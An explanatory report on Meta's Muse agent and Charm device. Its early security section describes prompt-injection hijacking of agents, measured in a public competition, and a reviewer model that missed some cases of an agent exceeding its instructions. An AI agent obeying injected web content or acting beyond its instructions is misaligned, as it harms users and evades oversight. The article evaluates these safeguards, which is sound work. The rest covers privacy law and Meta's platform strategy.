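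To book a haircut, Muse reads the salon's website, checks a private calendar and submits a form. Meta's own rule requires supervision for a task that combines all three, and Muse relies on Sentinel and the user's approval for that supervision.

There is little public evidence on that. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injection sometimes got past the guardrails in tests before the launch, but it gives no numbers. Meta's safety report on the original Muse Spark also covers prompt injection against the model when it works as an autonomous agent. But Meta has updated the model since then, and a test of the model alone can't show how many attacks Sentinel would stop.

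Better data exists for other companies' models. In March 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan and its partners published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the results of a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to take control of agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 of them, about 3%, succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

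Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem if an attacker can keep trying, because 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that an ordinary salon's website would take control of Muse is surely much lower, since the competitors were trying hard to break in and companies have released newer models since. Still, none of the 13 models resisted every attack, which should worry users.

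Anthropic has also tested a system that resembles Sentinel. In its coding tool, Claude Code, a second model can review proposed actions in place of the user. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The sample of 52 is small, and Sentinel may do better or worse. Meta does not appear to have published a comparable figure.

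### Approving without reading

A user's approval protects them only if they read what they are approving. After 50 requests that were all fine, a user will reasonably expect the next one to be fine too, and reading it carefully will probably feel like a waste of time. Eventually they tap "yes" as automatically as many people accept cookie notices. Anthropic found that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those actions may have deserved approval, but people who approve nearly everything get little practice at refusing.

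More requests can therefore make people less safe. Suppose Muse asks for approval 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and one request in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. The user would face about seven serious mistakes a year, and would probably miss six of them if they read only one request in ten properly.

Now suppose Muse asks only about the riskiest tenth of those actions, and that these include five of the seven mistakes. Someone who reads two requests a day carefully could catch all five, but the other two would go through unreviewed. Meta has made roughly this trade-off by having Muse ask only about sensitive actions.

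The balance depends on how accurately Meta sorts actions by risk. Even adding an event to a calendar may send invitations to 40 colleagues if the event is shared. Risk also depends on the person. A $60 purchase is trivial for some people and a week's groceries for others, so letting users set their own spending limits would be better than imposing one limit on everyone.

The Charm could lead people to approve more of the agent's requests hastily. Owners are often walking or doing something else, they see the details on a 2-inch screen or hear them read aloud, and saying "yes" takes even less thought than tapping. Muse could help by starting with whatever is unusual about a request, such as a higher price than last time or a recipient the user has never written to. For expensive or irreversible actions, it could also ask the owner to wait and check the details on a larger screen.

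### Recording other people

Owners can choose what to tell Muse, but the people around them usually can't. The microphones switch on when the owner presses the button to make an ordinary request, and they stay on much longer when the Charm takes meeting notes. The cameras presumably run only when the owner shows Muse something or starts a video chat.

The button should prevent one problem that Meta's glasses have had. In an October headline, TechSpot reported that Meta had admitted the glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase.

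It isn't clear whether the Charm has a light that shows other people when it is recording. Notes on its screen might alert someone sitting beside the owner, but not someone across a conference table. Meta's glasses have a light that flashes when the wearer takes a picture, but people still argue about the glasses. A German privacy agency found the light hard to see, especially outdoors and in direct sunlight, according to TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. The title indicates that Meta has at least stopped wearers from recording with the light covered.

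Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta executives have discussed leaving the light off for some planned features that would let wearers of the glasses later ask the AI about things they had seen or heard. Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and the plans could still change. But bystanders can't tell whether a camera keeps its footage, so a light would be useful either way.

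In the United States, recording a meeting may also be illegal without the other participants' consent. Federal law lets people record conversations they take part in without telling anyone, and most states follow the same rule. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. California lets people sue for at least $5,000 per violation if someone illegally records their confidential conversations. Other states have mixed rules, such as Oregon, which generally requires people to tell everyone present that they are recording a face-to-face conversation but requires only one participant's consent for a phone call.

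Even the looser rule covers only conversations the owner takes part in. An owner who leaves the room while the Charm keeps recording could break federal law if the people still there reasonably expect privacy. When people join a meeting from several states, it is safest to follow the strictest state's law. It takes only a few seconds to ask "Is everyone all right with Muse taking notes?" at the start and wait for the answers.

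People who agree to have a meeting recorded for notes may not have agreed to Meta's other uses of the audio. In August 2025, a California man sued the notetaking company Otter.ai, alleging that it had recorded people without their consent and used their conversations to train its AI. Meta could face a similar complaint if its default training setting covers meeting recordings. Owners can reduce the problem by turning off training before they record anyone.

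Bystanders also include children. TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reports that Muse has alarmed child-safety experts. Meta sells the Charm only to adults, but a parent who uses one at home will often have children within range of its microphones.

### A lost or stolen Charm

If a stranger finds a lost Charm, the fingerprint check should stop them from asking Muse for the owner's address or spending the owner's money. A thief probably wouldn't gain much by taking the Charm apart either, because the owner's passwords, email and saved preferences are in the cloud. The main exception would be any audio or pictures the Charm stores until it has a connection.

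A thief who grabs the Charm in the middle of a conversation might be able to keep talking to Muse until the device locks again. Requiring a fingerprint scan for each purchase would limit the damage, but it isn't clear whether Meta does this. If the screen shows reminders while the Charm is locked, a stranger could also read about a doctor's appointment.

An owner who loses a Charm can open Muse on a phone or the web, check the activity log for anything unfamiliar, and disconnect email and other sensitive services. They can also remove the Charm from their account if Meta's apps allow it. Someone who left their phone at home would first have to get back to it or borrow a computer, which would give a thief more time.

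Losing an unlocked phone would usually be worse than losing a Charm, because the phone has the Muse app on it, and often the owner's email and the text messages that banks use to confirm logins.

### Evidence Meta could publish

Most of Meta's assurances concern systems that only Meta can inspect. Outside auditors could test whether employees can open a user's virtual machine, whether any Muse data reaches the ad systems and whether the training switch works. They would need access to the running product, because reading Meta's policies would not have revealed the flaw in the sharing links.

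Security testers could attack Muse and Sentinel together and publish how often they succeed within one, ten and 100 attempts. They should include attacks that need the user's approval and measure how many people notice the harmful action, because assuming that users read every request would make the system look safer than it is.

Incident figures would help even more, especially the number of wrong purchases, unwanted deletions and unauthorized messages per million tasks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one task in 10,000 ends in a serious mistake, Meta would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no serious mistakes. Muse is popular enough that finding that many tasks should be easy, but checking them would be harder because users don't notice or report every mistake, and reviewers would need permission to look at what Muse had done.

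Publishing a complete list of retention periods would take Meta very little effort by comparison. The list should cover meeting audio, transcripts, camera images and backups, including what happens to each when a user deletes a conversation or tells Muse to forget something.

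## Whether it can reduce Meta's dependence on Apple and Google

Meta has long had to accept rules set by Apple and Google. Most people use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on phones that run Apple's or Google's operating system, and each company decides what apps on its system may do. The Charm runs Meta's own software and has its own mobile connection, so Meta sets far more of the rules for it.

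### What the phone makers control

Part of Apple's power comes from the App Store, the only ordinary way to install an iPhone app in the United States. In January 2019, Apple found that Facebook had broken its rules by using a certificate meant for employees' apps to distribute a data-collecting app to people outside the company. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working until Apple restored it about a day later. Google has less control over installation because Android users can get apps from other sources, though most use Google's store.

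Both companies also limit what an app can do in the background. An iPhone normally suspends an app soon after the user switches to another. These limits affect Muse less than most apps because the agent runs in a data center, but its notifications still reach phones through Apple's or Google's servers.

Apple and Google also have their own assistants. Holding an iPhone's side button normally starts Siri. Android phones usually come with Google's Gemini, although owners can choose a different default. Apple keeps iMessage closed to other companies' assistants, and Google restricts which apps in its store may ask to read text messages.

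Some of these limits protect users. An iPhone shows an orange dot when an app is using the microphone, and it makes apps ask before they use the camera. On the Charm, Meta decides what warnings to show, so owners have to trust Meta more as it becomes more independent.

### What the 2021 tracking change cost Meta

In April 2021, Apple showed how expensive this dependence could be when it introduced App Tracking Transparency. Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that apps from different companies could once read by default. If someone saw an ad for shoes on Instagram and then bought a pair in the store's own app, the code helped Meta connect the purchase to the ad. Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before reading the code, and an app receives only zeros if the user refuses.

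Without that connection, Meta had more trouble choosing whom to show an ad and proving to the store that the ad had worked. In February 2022, Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's changes would reduce the company's sales that year by about $10 billion, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta's shares fell by more than a quarter the next day, partly for other reasons.

The $10 billion was Meta's own estimate of lost sales, and Meta had campaigned against the change. But its revenue did fall slightly in 2022, its first annual decline since it went public. By 2024 revenue had reached about $165 billion, so the damage was serious but temporary.

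The dispute also soured relations between the two companies. *"Mommy and daddy" play nice* (Fried, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg told employees Facebook needed to "inflict pain" on Apple.

The Charm would do little to recover those sales. Its owners will still see Instagram ads on their phones and buy shoes in other companies' apps, where Apple's prompt applies. Meta has also promised to keep Muse's conversations out of its ad systems. Meta would have to sell about 33 million Charms at $299 to bring in $10 billion from the device, before paying for parts or Verizon service. That is more than three times as many as all the wearables it reportedly aimed to sell in the second half of 2026.

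### The Charm as a sign of Meta's plans

Siegler doesn't expect the Charm itself to free Meta from the iPhone. Because the device has its own connection and relies on voice, he calls it "more like a signal" of a future in which people's technology no longer centers on the phone.

Voice matters to this argument because Apple's and Google's strength lies partly in apps. A phone without a good selection of apps is hard to sell, as Microsoft learned with Windows Phone. Someone who asks Muse to book a table doesn't need a restaurant app, since the agent can use the restaurant's website from Meta's data center. If people did most things this way, a good agent would matter more to a new device's success than a wide selection of apps. Siegler suggests that agents such as Muse could become a kind of operating system.

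His reading fits Meta's choices. A Charm that used the owner's phone connection would have been simpler to build and would not have needed a deal with Verizon. But a cellular radio also makes the device more convenient, so Meta could have included one without any larger plan.

The argument is also better evidence of what Meta wants than of what it can achieve. Meta has wanted to escape the iPhone for more than a decade and hasn't yet managed to. Even if the Charm doesn't need to sell well, poor sales would suggest that a connected voice device is not enough to make people leave their phones behind.

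### Four earlier attempts

In April 2013, Facebook and HTC released the HTC First, a phone that showed Facebook posts on its home screen. It sold so badly that AT&T cut the price from $99 to 99 cents within a month. Facebook would still have depended on Google if the phone had sold well, because it ran Android.

The next year, Facebook agreed to buy the virtual-reality company Oculus for $2 billion. Oculus gave it a platform with its own app store, but people use headsets mostly at home and for limited periods. Siegler puts the total spent on this effort at more than $100 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, lost $4.5 billion in a single quarter on $353 million of revenue.

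Portal, the third attempt, was a video-calling screen for the home. Fortune (2017) described plans for a device with a laptop-sized touchscreen, evidently an early version of Portal. Facebook began selling Portals in November 2018 and gave up on the line in 2022, even though the pandemic had made video calls part of daily life.

Meta's camera glasses, which it has sold with Ray-Ban since 2021, have done better. But they connect to the wearer's phone, so their success hasn't given Meta much independence from Apple and Google. Siegler thinks the same problem held back Meta's unreleased smartwatch, which could never work as well with an iPhone as Apple's own watch does.

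Portals and recent Oculus headsets could already work without a phone nearby, as long as they had Wi-Fi. The Charm improves on them by working without a phone even away from Wi-Fi, such as on the street.

### How independent the Charm is

Whether the Charm needs a phone, or the cooperation of a company that Meta competes with, depends on the task.

| What the owner wants to do | What it requires |
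|---|---|
| Set up the device | An iPhone or Android phone with two Meta apps |
| Talk to Muse at home | Wi-Fi |
| Talk to Muse on a walk | Verizon coverage and an active plan |
| Talk to Muse with neither Wi-Fi nor Verizon | A paired phone with a connection |
| Make an ordinary call or send a text | A phone or another device with its own number |
| Continue an iMessage conversation | An Apple device, unless Apple opens iMessage |
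| Connect a Gmail account | Google's approval of Meta's app, as well as the user's |
| Buy something from Amazon | Amazon's consent for Muse, or another way to shop |

The Charm depends least on Apple and Google once it is set up and has a signal. Apple could not then disable it by removing Muse from the App Store, but new customers with iPhones would have trouble setting one up.

The Charm's need for a phone during setup may be a temporary weakness. The iPhone needed a computer running iTunes for activation until October 2011, more than four years after it went on sale. It still took over much of what people did on computers. Meta could presumably let owners set up a later Charm on its own screen or through a website.

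Calls may also be easier to add than iMessage. Verizon's Number Share service lets an Apple Watch use its owner's iPhone number when the phone is elsewhere, and the carrier offers it for some other connected devices too. Meta and Verizon might be able to give a future Charm its owner's usual number, but only Apple can open iMessage to it.

Google's influence extends beyond Android, which makes it easier to miss. An iPhone owner may keep email and a calendar with Google, which reviews outside apps that ask to read Gmail. If Google tightened its rules for those apps, Muse would become less useful on the Charm as well as on phones.

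Regulators could remove some of these limits without any new hardware. Apple began letting iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button to another company's voice assistant after a competition law took full effect there in December 2025. In March 2025, the European Commission ordered Apple to make iPhones work better with other companies' devices, including by sharing notifications with them. Meta sells the Charm only in the United States, so neither change helps current owners much.

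### What Meta gains from Verizon

By using Verizon, Meta replaces some of its dependence on phone makers with dependence on a carrier. Verizon controls coverage, and its network can slow the Charm down. A price increase could also drive away owners once their free year ends.

This is probably a good exchange for Meta. Apple and Google both offer assistants that compete with Muse, while Verizon mainly wants to sell connections. Verizon doesn't review each new Muse feature or decide which assistant a button opens. Meta could also make a deal with AT&T or T-Mobile for a later model, but it has no third major phone platform to use.

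However, the free year costs Meta money because it has to arrange a connection for each activated Charm, whereas Muse on a phone uses one the owner already pays for. If Verizon charged Meta $5 a month per device, a million Charms would cost $60 million for the year. Meta can easily afford that, but the expense would be harder to justify if most owners kept the device at home on Wi-Fi.

### What Bosworth said about phones and Apple

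On 3 December, Bloomberg published Mark Gurman's podcast interview with Bosworth and Dye. Gurman asked whether Meta might make a larger rectangular device with a screen, much like a smartphone. Bosworth replied, "I'd consider it." According to Horne, Bosworth mentioned watching media as one reason to want a bigger display.

Some accounts made this sound more definite. Sina's *Meta考虑开发类手机设备，以Muse AI助手为核心重构硬件产品布局* (2026), a digest from the Chinese outlet Jiemian, says Meta is considering developing a phone-like device, but the only remark it reports on this is that Bosworth was open to one. Siegler goes further and predicts there will "clearly" be a Muse phone at some point, but that is his inference. Bosworth gave no date, price or specifications in the reported remarks, and executives often decline to rule things out.

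Bosworth was firmer about the planned range of devices. Faisal quotes him as saying, "It's Muse at the center." Apple, by contrast, has built its product line around the iPhone. If Meta follows this plan, it won't need any one device to match the iPhone, but it will need several that people want to keep using.

Bosworth also said Meta's relations with Apple were improving daily, according to Sina's *Meta称与苹果关系逐渐缓和，认为苹果AI布局落后为双方合作创造机会* (2026), another Jiemian digest. He argued that Apple had little reason to work with others when it was ahead, but that it had now fallen behind in AI. EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation* (2026) lists the areas he named: data, computing resources, talent and models. He expects the companies to work together while still competing.

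This account of Apple's weakness comes from a rival, and Bosworth has reasons to promote it. He added that some Apple employees were considering other jobs, a claim that suits Meta, which has hired Apple's designers. AppleInsider's *Meta exec touts newfound Apple love-in amid AI tech power shift* (2026) reports that a Meta executive hinted that Apple's change of leadership had helped. John Ternus is now Apple's chief executive, and Tim Cook, who clashed with Zuckerberg for years, is executive chairman.

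Stronger evidence than Bosworth's word suggests that relations between Apple and Meta have warmed. In October, the companies got Muse Spark Open, a model that anyone can download, running on two or four linked Mac Studio computers. Wang told Fried that the companies had worked together for several months. *Apple and Meta Join Forces to Run Massive AI Model* (Quintet, 2026) reports that Ternus and Zuckerberg both celebrated the partnership publicly. Meta has also made apps for the iPad, Apple TV and CarPlay, Apple's system for car screens.

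None of this gives Muse access to iMessage or Siri's place on the iPhone. The Mac project let Apple show off expensive computers and helped Meta spread its model, so neither company had to give up much. Fried suggests that Apple using Meta's models in its own AI features would be a bigger step. That might bring Meta many more users, but it would make Meta more dependent on Apple.

### Devices from OpenAI, Amazon and others

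Other companies also want an AI device that doesn't have to be a phone. When Zuckerberg showed the Charm in September, Fried wrote that Meta had moved ahead of OpenAI and Apple, among others. Most competing products were still plans or rumors in early December.

| Company | Device | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A device designed with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief | In development |
| Amazon | Bee, a small wearable that records and summarizes conversations | On sale, used with a phone app |
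| Apple | A wearable AI pin or pendant | Reported but not announced |
| SpaceX | A phone | Company denies building one |
| Meta | An AI pendant | Reported plan for internal testing by spring 2027 |

OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to buy Ive's hardware startup for about $6.5 billion. It said in a February 2026 court filing that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. On that schedule, Meta has a lead of at least three months. OpenAI already has an agent, Dots, that Siegler ranks alongside Muse, so its device could arrive with capable software. Its relations with Apple seem worse than Meta's, judging by a 30 November post that Tsai links to, titled "OpenAI Countersues Apple".

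Amazon bought the wearable startup Bee in 2025. Bee's device needs a phone, so it does less than the Charm to get around Apple and Google. But Amazon owns the largest online store in the United States and keeps Muse out of it. If Amazon released a connected device that could shop there, it would have an advantage Meta can't easily copy.

OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX have all dismissed rumors that they are building phones. Siegler argues that even if the denials are true, a company can try to make the iPhone less central without making a direct substitute. His theory is plausible, but it could apply to almost any gadget these companies release.

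An internal memo by Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of wearables, discussed the company's own pendant. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the memo also proposed more kinds of glasses and a range of devices for businesses, partly to stem the hardware division's losses. If Meta also sells a pendant, it will be harder to tell whether people want the Charm itself or just some way to reach Muse.

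### Replacement or accessory

Sales figures alone can't show whether the Charm is replacing phone use. Apple has sold watches with their own cellular connections since 2017, but most owners still use them as accessories to their phones.

Moving requests from a phone to a Charm would not change much either. If someone makes 30 requests a day at 20 seconds each, moving them all would cut their phone use by ten minutes, or about 4% for a person who spends four hours a day on the phone. Their phone use would fall much further only if the Charm also kept them from scrolling after each request, or if Muse took over tasks they used to do in other apps.

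A trial that lent Charms to a random half of a group of Muse users could also track everyone's phone use and how long they go out without a phone. An owner who leaves their phone at home for an hour each Sunday is using the Charm as an accessory. If many owners left their phones at home on most workdays, that would be much stronger evidence that the Charm can replace a phone, especially if they kept doing so after the free year.

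The clearest sign of reduced dependence would be people canceling their phone plans or giving up their phones. This is unlikely with the current Charm, because it can't make emergency calls. A more realistic early sign would be people keeping their old phones longer because they need them less.

Meta could become less dependent on Apple and Google even if people keep carrying phones, because where people begin tasks and which company sets the terms matter more to its business. Apple normally takes up to 30% of a digital subscription bought inside an iPhone app, or as much as $6 of Muse's $20 monthly price. Meta can avoid that fee when a customer subscribes on its website, and it could do the same by selling subscriptions through the Charm. Meta could measure its progress by the share of Muse tasks and subscriptions that begin outside Apple's and Google's systems. If Muse grew but that share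 stayed small, Meta would still need Apple and Google to reach most of Muse's users.
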